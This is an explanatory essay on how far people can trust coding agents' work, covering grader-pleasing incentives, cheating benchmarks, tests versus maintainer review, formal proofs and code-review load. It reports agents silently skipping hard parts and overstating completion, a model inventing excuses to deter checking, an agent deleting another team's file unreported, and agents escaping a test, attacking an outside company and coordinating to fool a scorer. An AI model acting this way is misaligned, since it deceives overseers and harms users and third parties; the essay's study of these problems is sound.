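Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of getting a difficult part right (p = 0.6) and the grader catches 30% of omissions (d = 0.3). On average, trying scores 0.6, skipping the part without saying so scores 0.7, and admitting the omission scores 0. For an easy part with p = 0.95, skipping scores better only if the grader misses more than 95% of omissions. The numbers are invented, but the inequality 1 − d > p predicts the pattern Greenblatt describes, in which agents skip parts that are both difficult and hard to check. The agent doesn't have to do this calculation or intend to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whichever habit scores better.

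There is some direct evidence that training can have this effect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a tendency to please the grader. However, it comes from one run of an older model and doesn't show how much of the tendency survives in a released product.

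*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during such training. It predicts that making training more varied without using more compute favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The intuition is that working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind helps only there. If the prediction is right, adding more kinds of task won't solve the problem unless the grading is also good.

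Limited ability is a rival explanation. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which takes the training explanation seriously, acknowledges that models may do poor work on hard-to-check tasks because they never received useful feedback on them, or may not try very hard. The first possibility fits the seven-hour run well. An agent that admits an omission when asked may not have known about it earlier, because the question gives it a reason to compare the work with the instructions, perhaps for the first time. Greenblatt is also unsure on this point.

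The explanations make different predictions. A believable description of how someone will check the work should improve it considerably if the model is trying to satisfy its grader, but shouldn't help much if the model lacks the skill. One commenter on Greenblatt's post, who runs a software security company, says much of the company's job is giving agents the impression that it can check every aspect of what they do, which is anecdotal support for the grader explanation. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* also reports AISI's conclusion that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, not only on raw capability.

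Context limits explain some of the early stopping. If a model fails in training whenever it runs out of context, training favors wrapping up before that happens. Greenblatt thinks Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete mainly because its context window is larger. But Opus 4.6 also stopped long before its window was full, and a shortage of space doesn't explain why a report leaves out what the agent skipped, since a single sentence would have been enough to mention it.

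### Whether this counts as misalignment

Greenblatt was arguing against people, many of them at AI companies, who believe that current models are well aligned, meaning that they genuinely try to do what they're supposed to do. The longest comment came from a company researcher whom others call Sam. He accepted the observations and had come to think that models behave this way more often than he'd realised, but he thought the post missed some good news. A few years ago, people feared that models this capable might secretly pursue power or strategically undermine their own oversight, and Sam saw no sign of that. The behaviour Greenblatt described looked to him like learned habits, which he considered easier to detect than a strategy and less likely to do serious harm.

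Greenblatt agreed with most of this but found it less reassuring, because he had never thought scheming likely at this level of ability. His reconstructed estimate of its likelihood in models like Mythos Preview was about 2%. He had wrongly expected companies not to release models that cheated so obviously, because he thought the cheating would be easy to train away. He had also wrongly expected models that cheated this much to cover it up more often and admit it less.

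Sam's distinction matters to someone who delegates code because a model that oversells out of habit will usually tell the truth when asked directly, while one that conceals strategically would not. Another commenter pointed to an exception in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, in which Mythos Preview never started a subtask. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it. The card draws on several versions of the model, so the released version may not do this.

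Several commenters compared agents with employees, who also have reasons to look more competent than they are. One argued that the problem might be easier to fix in AI, since changing a model costs less than reforming an organisation. Others replied that a person caught hiding a mistake usually feels shame and has a job to lose. Greenblatt wrote that he would consider a colleague who behaved like these models pathologically dishonest. One commenter thought this unfair, because a manager who saw a hundred new recruits make the same first mistake wouldn't call young people pathological. That objection is reasonable as a point about the recruits' character, but the manager would still have good reason to check the next recruit's work.

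The most worrying objection is that a model's motives may be easier to fix than its failures on hard tasks. Even if developers trained away the overselling, a model could still produce wrong answers that convinced its users and passed its own checks. Those answers would be harder to spot because the symptoms people now complain about would be gone.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The widest comparison of recent models comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times.

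| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

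The scenarios cover tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one, an agent had to free up space in a store of build files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion is an unauthorised action like those at PocketOS, and the missing report made the job look clean. But the score doesn't measure how often an agent quietly skips a hard part or reports partial work as complete, which is most of what Greenblatt complained about.

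Earlier models from some of the same companies look worse in other tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's cheating rates from 475 cybersecurity runs per model, including 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously evaluated. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

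In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that, within a year, the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. He was more confident that agents would no longer stop without good reason than that they would report honestly on their work. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 later that month, it claimed progress on several of these problems, and one commenter who had tried the model agreed that it left less of the work undone.

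Eight months on, the 70% forecast looks reasonable for the leading models, at least for cheating. The stronger forecast looks doubtful, because OpenAI's monitor raised milder flags, which include false claims of success, on about one in seven of GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding tasks. Neither Gray Swan's scores nor OpenAI's are conclusive, because Greenblatt's forecast is about tasks that are as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones. A model that handles last year's refactoring honestly may still exaggerate its success on the much larger projects that people now give it. Greenblatt also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on work so hard to check that experts disagree about its quality.

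## What tests, measurements and proofs can establish

An agent's final message is weak evidence about its work, so people also use checks, which are procedures that accept or reject a result. A check doesn't depend on the agent's account, and a computer can often run it thousands of times overnight. But passing a check is evidence only about what the check covers.

Suppose the hotel's agent has just written the refund feature, and agents get refunds for group bookings right about half the time. How far a passed test should change the manager's mind follows from a standard rule of probability:

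odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that correct work passes ÷ chance that faulty work passes)

The odds that the code handles group refunds correctly start at 1 to 1. A test that cancels a one-night booking for a single guest doesn't change them, because code with faulty group refunds passes as often as correct code does. A thousand more such tests wouldn't change them either. If the test instead cancels several group bookings at different stages of payment, faulty code might pass only 20% of the time. Assuming correct code always passes, a pass would then raise the odds to 5 to 1.

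### Five kinds of check

Some checks, when passed, rule out faults in what they cover more firmly than others do. This table lists them from most to least firm.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated property holds in every case the statement covers | Whether the statement expresses what people want |
| Comparison with a trusted reference program | The two programs behaved alike on every input tried | Other inputs, faults in the reference, and anything not compared, such as speed |
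| Acceptance tests | The software gave the expected results in the chosen cases | All other cases |
| Numerical score | One quantity reached a certain level | Whether that quantity tracks what people want |
| Judgment of taste | This reviewer approves | Whether the next reviewer would |

A reference program ranks above acceptance tests because it can supply the right answer for any input. Someone has to work out the expected result of each handwritten test, but with a reference program, a computer can check the agent's code on millions of random inputs.

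Tests can also check a general rule, such as "no refund exceeds what the guest paid", instead of a list of examples. A computer can then search for inputs that break the rule. An agent built by Anthropic inferred such rules from existing code and found bugs in the widely used Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and Pandas.

A more certain check is not always more useful. A proof that a booking calendar never crashes is more certain than a receptionist's opinion of it, but the receptionist can object to anything, including things nobody thought to specify. When the instruction is "make it good", ten minutes of the receptionist's feedback may be more useful than the proof.

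### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

In August 2025 METR compared acceptance tests with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text, counting characters as a reader would, so a family emoji counts as one character even though it consists of several joined together. A developer on the project had written 26 tests for the function, and the agent could not see them. The tests cover ordinary words, emoji, Hindi, Chinese and positions counted from the end of the text.

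These tests can't show whether the documentation explains the function or whether anyone else could maintain the code. No test of the function's output could reveal that the agent's version contains a special case that never runs. The special case is for text with zero visible characters, but the function's count is always at least one.

The agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed every test, and found none ready to merge. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that they would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours that a typical task had taken the original developers. Passing the tests was therefore good evidence that the agent had done most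 of the work, but not that it had finished.

METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study judged by the projects' own maintainers, who decide what to merge. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from past problems in open-source projects, which scores each fix by running tests. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

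The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Maintainer acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

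The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A rough 95% range is 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap is real, but the 24.2-point figure is only approximate.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting work that had passed. Some changes were poor code, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the software. Others didn't fix the problem, which is the most serious failure of the tests because they were meant to detect that. The mix of failures varied by model. Maintainers approved barely more of Claude Opus 4's changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but fewer of Opus 4's changes failed the tests and more were rejected only for poor code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

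The agents had one attempt each and could not revise their work after feedback. Human contributors usually can, and the human-written changes in the comparison had already been revised this way before they were merged. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of passing review, and expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. Other conditions favoured the agents. For example, the maintainers ignored missing tests, a common reason for sending work back.

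The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and later models write better code. Digital Applied (2026), quoting an Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the harder part of the FrontierCode coding benchmark, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8. But FrontierCode scores whether a change is correct, so we can't tell from the improvement whether maintainers would now accept more of the work that passes. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. That trend did not hold for scikit-learn, and it shrank when METR counted only the models that led at their release.

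Evidence from ordinary work is more encouraging. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes a system at his company that turns customers' support tickets into pull requests. A human reviews each pull request, and so far nobody has found one that tried to fix a nonexistent bug. Luu doesn't report how many the reviewers sent back.

### Tests that reject correct work

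Tests can also be wrong in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. In eight months, leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI examined these in two ways. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use it.

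Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions. For example, a test might require the error message "Room unavailable" and fail a program that displays "No room available". In other tasks, the instructions left out a whole requirement that the hidden tests enforced, or led the model towards the wrong behaviour. A fourth group had the fault that METR found, with tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

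OpenAI says the tests are overly strict because developers wrote them alongside particular changes, to confirm those changes, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. When someone later uses the same tests to grade a different solution, incidental details of the original one become requirements.

The figures also imply that models pass many broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the sound ones, so a score of 80.3% must include at least 10 points from broken tasks, about a third of them. Tests that check too little probably account for some of these passes. In other cases, a model may have guessed a detail the task left out, or remembered the original fix from its training data.

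Among 27 problems from SWE-bench Verified, METR found only one where maintainers approved work that the tests had rejected. That sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 10%, and OpenAI had found design faults in that benchmark too.

Overly strict tests do more harm when a task is open-ended, because there are more acceptable results that they could reject. If the hotel asks for a clearer calendar and its old tests require the "Next" button to be in a particular corner, an agent that has to pass them will keep the button there, even if moving it would have been the best improvement.

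### A rising score and a program that is no better

A score gives an agent something to improve at every step, which is why the scored tasks in the experiment by Liang and colleagues were so well suited to long loops. But a score can also rise when the work hasn't improved. Luu used coding agents to build a program that plays Azul, a tile-laying board game. An obvious way to measure progress is to have each new version play the earlier ones and calculate a rating from the results. Luu found it very easy to make a series of changes that raised this rating by 1,000 or 2,000 points without making the program any better against humans or programs with a different style.

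Board-game ratings usually follow the Elo system, in which a lead of d points gives an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 1,000 points means an expected score of 99.7%, so the new version would beat the old one almost every time. But every earlier version grew out of the one before and shares its habits, and a new version can win by exploiting those habits. A person who plays differently doesn't have them. The rating was accurate about the opponents it covered, and they were the wrong opponents.

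Playing against a stronger opponent would have exposed this, but no superhuman Azul program was available. Training error was not a substitute, because it could fall without the program winning more games. Luu plotted many measures at once and looked for anything odd. At one stage, the program nearly always began in the second column. He responded by sometimes swapping the columns partway through a training game, so that the program learned when any column was worth filling. This made its play sounder in general, whereas lowering the value of the second column would have hidden the symptom. The program reached superhuman strength after about five hours of Luu's time, and the player he describes as the Azul world champion thought it was probably the stronger of the two.

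Agents did much worse at this when they worked alone. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable proposed many of the same bad ideas as models from late 2025, although Fable could continue by itself after 15 to 20 corrections. Winning at Azul is a very clear goal, but the agents couldn't tell that their measure of progress had stopped measuring progress.

Scores are also noisy. Luu tested "caveman mode", an instruction to write tersely that is supposed to save money, by having an agent speed up some code. After two runs each, the terse agent cost an average of $12.45 and the ordinary one $40.38. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21, so most of the apparent saving was luck.

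The speed of the resulting code also varied. On average, the ordinary agent's code ran 1.01 times as fast as the original and the terse agent's ran 1.03 times as fast. That difference of 0.02 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.075 among results from a single setup, and detecting it reliably would take about 220 runs of each agent. An agent that tries each change once and keeps those that raise the score by 2% will mostly keep changes that scored higher by chance.

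### Why unmeasured qualities decline

Luu concludes that in projects where agents make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, "everything that's not constrained from degrading will rapidly degrade". This can happen even if the agents are careful and don't game the checks. Suppose the team merges 500 changes a day, and one in 100 makes the hotel's booking page slightly slower to load. Without a test for loading time, about five changes a day slow the page down and nothing reverses them. If a test fails whenever the page takes more than two seconds to load, the changes that push it over the limit go back for repair.

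Some changes will speed the page up by accident, but there are usually more ways to make working software worse than better. Agents may also make an unmeasured quality worse to improve a measured one, for example by loading every booking in advance so that searches run faster.

"Rapidly" is one practitioner's impression, and the speed must depend on the number and quality of the changes a team makes. A decline is consistent with the erosion that Orlanski and colleagues found in agents' code, on a benchmark whose tests covered only behaviour.

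Writing more checks helps until the team runs out of qualities to check. Luu finds that models are poor at thinking of such qualities. Without direction, they write tests and random test generators that cover too little, although even these generators often find serious bugs within minutes. He has not managed to build a loop that keeps improving software without outside feedback, such as an occasional correction from a person or evidence from real use. The system that handles support tickets provides some of this feedback. When a customer reports a bug, the system tries to write a fix and extend the tests to catch that bug and perhaps related ones.

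### A compiler checked against another compiler

Agents do better on large builds when a trusted program already does the same job. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines over almost 2,000 sessions, which cost $20,000 in model fees. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

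The agents made a lot of progress with ordinary tests, because a compiler has many small features that they could fix separately. Linux was harder because the only test was whether it started, and all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to start, the bug had to involve the selected files, and the script could narrow it down by compiling some of them with GCC instead. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files.

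This is strong evidence that the compiler translates real programs correctly. The comparison did not cover speed, and the compiler's output ran more slowly than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. It also did not cover the quality of the compiler's own code, which Carlini considered reasonable but well below what an expert would write. Towards the end, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked. The project is evidence that agents can build something very large with little supervision when they can check their work against a reference, but the qualities that the comparison did not cover were visibly worse.

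### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The best counterexample to the worry about long unsupervised runs is a recent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced a version that a computer can check from beginning to end. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, and one researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which part to finish soon.

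The agents wrote in Lean, a language that rejects any proof step that doesn't follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. Human experts are far less reliable at checking proofs. Wiles presented an earlier version of his proof in 1993, and reviewers worked on it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles took a year to repair it. The agents' proof is 13 million lines long, and nobody has to read them to know that the theorem follows.

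The strict checker wasn't enough by itself. In early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Peng and collaborators. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind the platform, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could pick any unproved statement that was ready to work on, and could rely on the statements below it without knowing how other agents had proved them. The final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, each checked separately, so a mistake in one couldn't affect the others undetected, as a bad design decision in a codebase can.

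Later models needed less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. They coordinated through an ordinary shared database, with one agent assigning work to the other 999. The prompt gave them a head start by including 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, and 47 smaller results from the first proof. Their version was just under two million lines, one-seventh the length of the first. Lean accepts both versions, so passing a proof checker does not show that a proof is concise.

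Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, called the first proof an extraordinary achievement. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks that it shows how far formalisation has come but that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. The agents followed a published, simplified account of Wiles's proof. They also had an exact goal and a checker that would reject an incomplete proof.

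These runs show that agents can work for days with little supervision. They are much weaker evidence about "make it good", because the theorem makes clear what counts as success, so the first premise of the argument for worry doesn't apply.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Proof checkers can also verify ordinary programs, though until recently this was too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

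The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding it random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 MB at 239 places where the fuzzer feeds data into the libraries. They show that the compiled program exits normally for all these inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a type of processor called RISC-V.

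This guarantee is valuable because attackers often break into systems by exploiting memory errors. But it is narrow, since a library that turned every photograph upside down could satisfy it, as could a refund calculator that always paid out double. "Never crashes" is easy to state for 123 different libraries because it doesn't depend on what each library is for.

### Whether the statement says what people meant

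A proof establishes only its formal statement, so a person still has to check that the statement matches what was intended. If someone had stated Fermat's Last Theorem for values of n both greater than 2 and less than 2, Lean would have accepted a one-line proof, since no such n exists. Anthropic guarded against such a mistake with a program that confirmed the theorem's statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

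Software rarely comes with a ready-made specification to check it against, and a model may write both the specification and the program. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines what "verified" can mean in that situation. The study used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny function can carry "ensures" clauses, which state what must be true of its result, and the verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies them. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,640 solutions to simple problems, using a method from an earlier research project, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of them.

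Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had an ensures clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. For most of the rest, the verifier had confirmed properties such as that the program would eventually stop, but not that it solved the problem. The earlier method's example prompt contained no ensures clauses, so these figures reflect the method more than the model's ability. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a clause can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. For example, a program that doubles a number needs only a clause requiring the result to be twice the input.

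Even a clause that refers to a specification can be too weak. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. The verifier therefore accepts a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

To see how often verified programs were wrong, the researchers ran their own system, which rejects any program whose clauses don't refer to the specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the programs it accepted still failed hidden tests. The most likely cause is an unsuitable specification, although a faulty test or an error in translating from Dafny to the final language could also explain a failure. Testing is a weaker check than verification, but it caught mistakes that verification missed because the tests came from someone who knew what the programs were meant to do. Verification was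 also hard to satisfy, and on the more difficult set only 7.8% of attempts succeeded from start to finish.

A proof can also be about something slightly different from the software that people run. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how the head of Claude Code had Opus 5.5 restate a software kit in Lean and got 16 bug-fixing pull requests from a few short prompts. They consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding them, but a proof about a restatement applies to the product only if the restatement is faithful. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work, so they have a reason to stress how much expertise it still needs. However, they conclude that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications, and the Dafny results suggest the same.

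The software around a verified program can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The proof did not cover Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, and the fuzzing exposed a memory error there.

How much labour this saves depends on how long the statement is compared with the work. A person can read Fermat's theorem in a few seconds instead of reading 13 million lines. "No refund exceeds what the guest paid" is nearly as short, and an agent could probably prove it about the hotel's booking system. A full specification of the system would have to define group bookings, instalments, cancellations and every exception the staff make for regular guests. It might be as long as the code, and whoever wrote it would first have to decide what a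 good booking system does.

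## Whether people still need to read the code

When tests and proofs can't settle whether a change is good, another programmer traditionally reads it. The fourth premise of the argument for worry is that this review takes much of the time that delegation saved. Some experienced programmers have stopped reading agents' code for that reason, while others reject any change they can't explain. They disagree partly because code review serves several purposes.

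### What review is for

Review catches faults, including some that tests miss, as METR's merge study showed when maintainers rejected many changes that had passed.

Reading the code also keeps a person's knowledge of the system current, even when there are no faults to find. A developer who has read a hotel's new refund code knows where to look when a guest disputes a charge.

And it makes someone responsible. If the new code charges guests twice, the hotel can ask whoever approved it to explain and repair it.

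Better tests can replace much of the code reading people do to find faults, but people don't learn how refunds work from a passing test, and a person still has to answer to an angry guest.

Agents make it harder for a reviewer to understand a change. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani points out that human authors know why they wrote the code as they did. An agent's reasoning usually disappears once the change is finished, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. He quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani thinks better tools can solve much of this, such as by attaching a record of what the agent tried and ruled out.

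### More code than anyone can read

Suppose that a developer can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour and can spare two hours a day for it. A colleague who writes 100 lines a day by hand takes up 20 minutes of that time. If the colleague instead runs three agents that each produce 500 lines a day, reading it all takes

1,500 ÷ 300 = 5 hours

The reader gets through 600 lines each day and leaves 900. After 20 working days, 18,000 unread lines are either waiting in a queue or already in the product. Doubling the reading time would still leave 300 lines a day. At the same reading speed, the 64,025 lines of TypeScript that Gricha's agent added would take 213 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time reading.

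These reading speeds and outputs are assumptions, and the calculation treats every line as equally worth reading. It also treats the 1,500 lines as fixed, although the team can ask for smaller changes or run fewer agents. Much of Gricha's new code was unnecessary, which was a bigger problem than whether anyone read it.

The most dramatic measurements come from companies that sell products for this problem. Osmani cites Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers and found that the median review took 441.5% longer as teams adopted AI more heavily, while merges with no review rose by 31.3%. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* reports that 76% of developers can't verify AI-written code fast enough. Osmani also uses GitClear's figures to argue that AI produces four times the code for about a tenth more value. That comparison mixes two baselines, because the fourfold increase is relative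 to non-users, while the 12% gain in value is relative to the same AI users a year earlier.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found a much smaller effect. People went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both results could be true, because a pull request that waits a week for its only review takes a long time but counts as one round. If so, the main problem is the wait for review rather than the difficulty of each change.

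### Who reads agents' code now

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) summarises a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe that LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, released in November 2026. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45%, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote.

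CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. "Very confident" is also a demanding standard, and the survey doesn't measure how many engineers fully understood their human colleagues' code before agents arrived. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 45% could be off by about five points.

Of the same respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes tests. A change can therefore count as reviewed even when nobody knows how it works. Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, with 48% choosing the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

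Public records suggest less human review than the 82% implies. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. In repositories that receive pull requests from both people and agents, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found reviews on 71.08% of the agents' pull requests. People took part in reviewing only 42.37% of those, or about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. A quarter of the human comments were commands to an agent rather than assessments of the code.

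These records come from public projects, while LeadDev asked engineers and managers about their own organisations, so the two may describe different kinds of work. A maintainer may also read a change without leaving a comment. More surprisingly, people took part in only 47.07% of reviews of human-written work, so automated review had become normal for everyone's code in these repositories.

### Believed and measured speed

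Developers' impressions are a poor guide to whether the extra reviewing is worth it. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and it randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers had expected AI to speed them up substantially and still believed afterwards that it had.

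That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though neither estimate rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the real speedup is likely to be larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 25% for the developer who gained the most.

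Self-reported speedups are still far higher than measured ones. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedups, gave the lowest estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work. The survey and the experiment covered different people and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference is exaggeration.

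The trial also relied on the time developers recorded for their own tasks. An 18% saving on a two-hour task is about 22 minutes. If a colleague then needs 22 more minutes to review the result, the team saves no time, even though the person who ran the agent finished sooner.

### Losing track of one's own code

Two independent experiments tested how well people understand code that AI wrote for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

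The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own programs, such as what a function was for or how the site would change if one line changed. The agent had shown them each edit and let them reject it, but this chance to review the code did not give them the understanding that the others got from writing it. Students who accepted edits automatically or pasted the task description into the prompt understood less, though less engaged students may simply have been more likely to do either.

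All the students then added features with only the chatbot's help. The agent users did slightly better because they started from more complete programs. After the researchers adjusted for that head start, the agent users did worse, though they still preferred the agent.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller loss. Its 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both. On average, participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written by hand and finished the search 20% faster. Only 36% said they understood that code better, so some may not have noticed the loss.

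Both experiments used tiny programs, and the models they tested are now well behind the best. Newer models may write clearer code, but they also write far more of it, and neither study can show how these effects would combine in a large system.

Oertel and colleagues call the students' shortfall "cognitive debt", which means understanding a system too little for the task at hand. A person needs that understanding when the agent gets stuck, or when the next task is to decide what the system should do. Otherwise, someone who also delegates the next task to an agent may never need it.

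### Understanding every change

The programmer Vinicius Brasil holds the strictest of the common positions. In *When I reject AI code even if it works* (2026), he says he rejects an agent's change if he can't explain its approach in his own words. He also rejects changes that are bigger than the problem, add abstractions before anyone has shown a need for them, or make the system harder to reason about. He supports AI review but wants human review to be compulsory alongside it.

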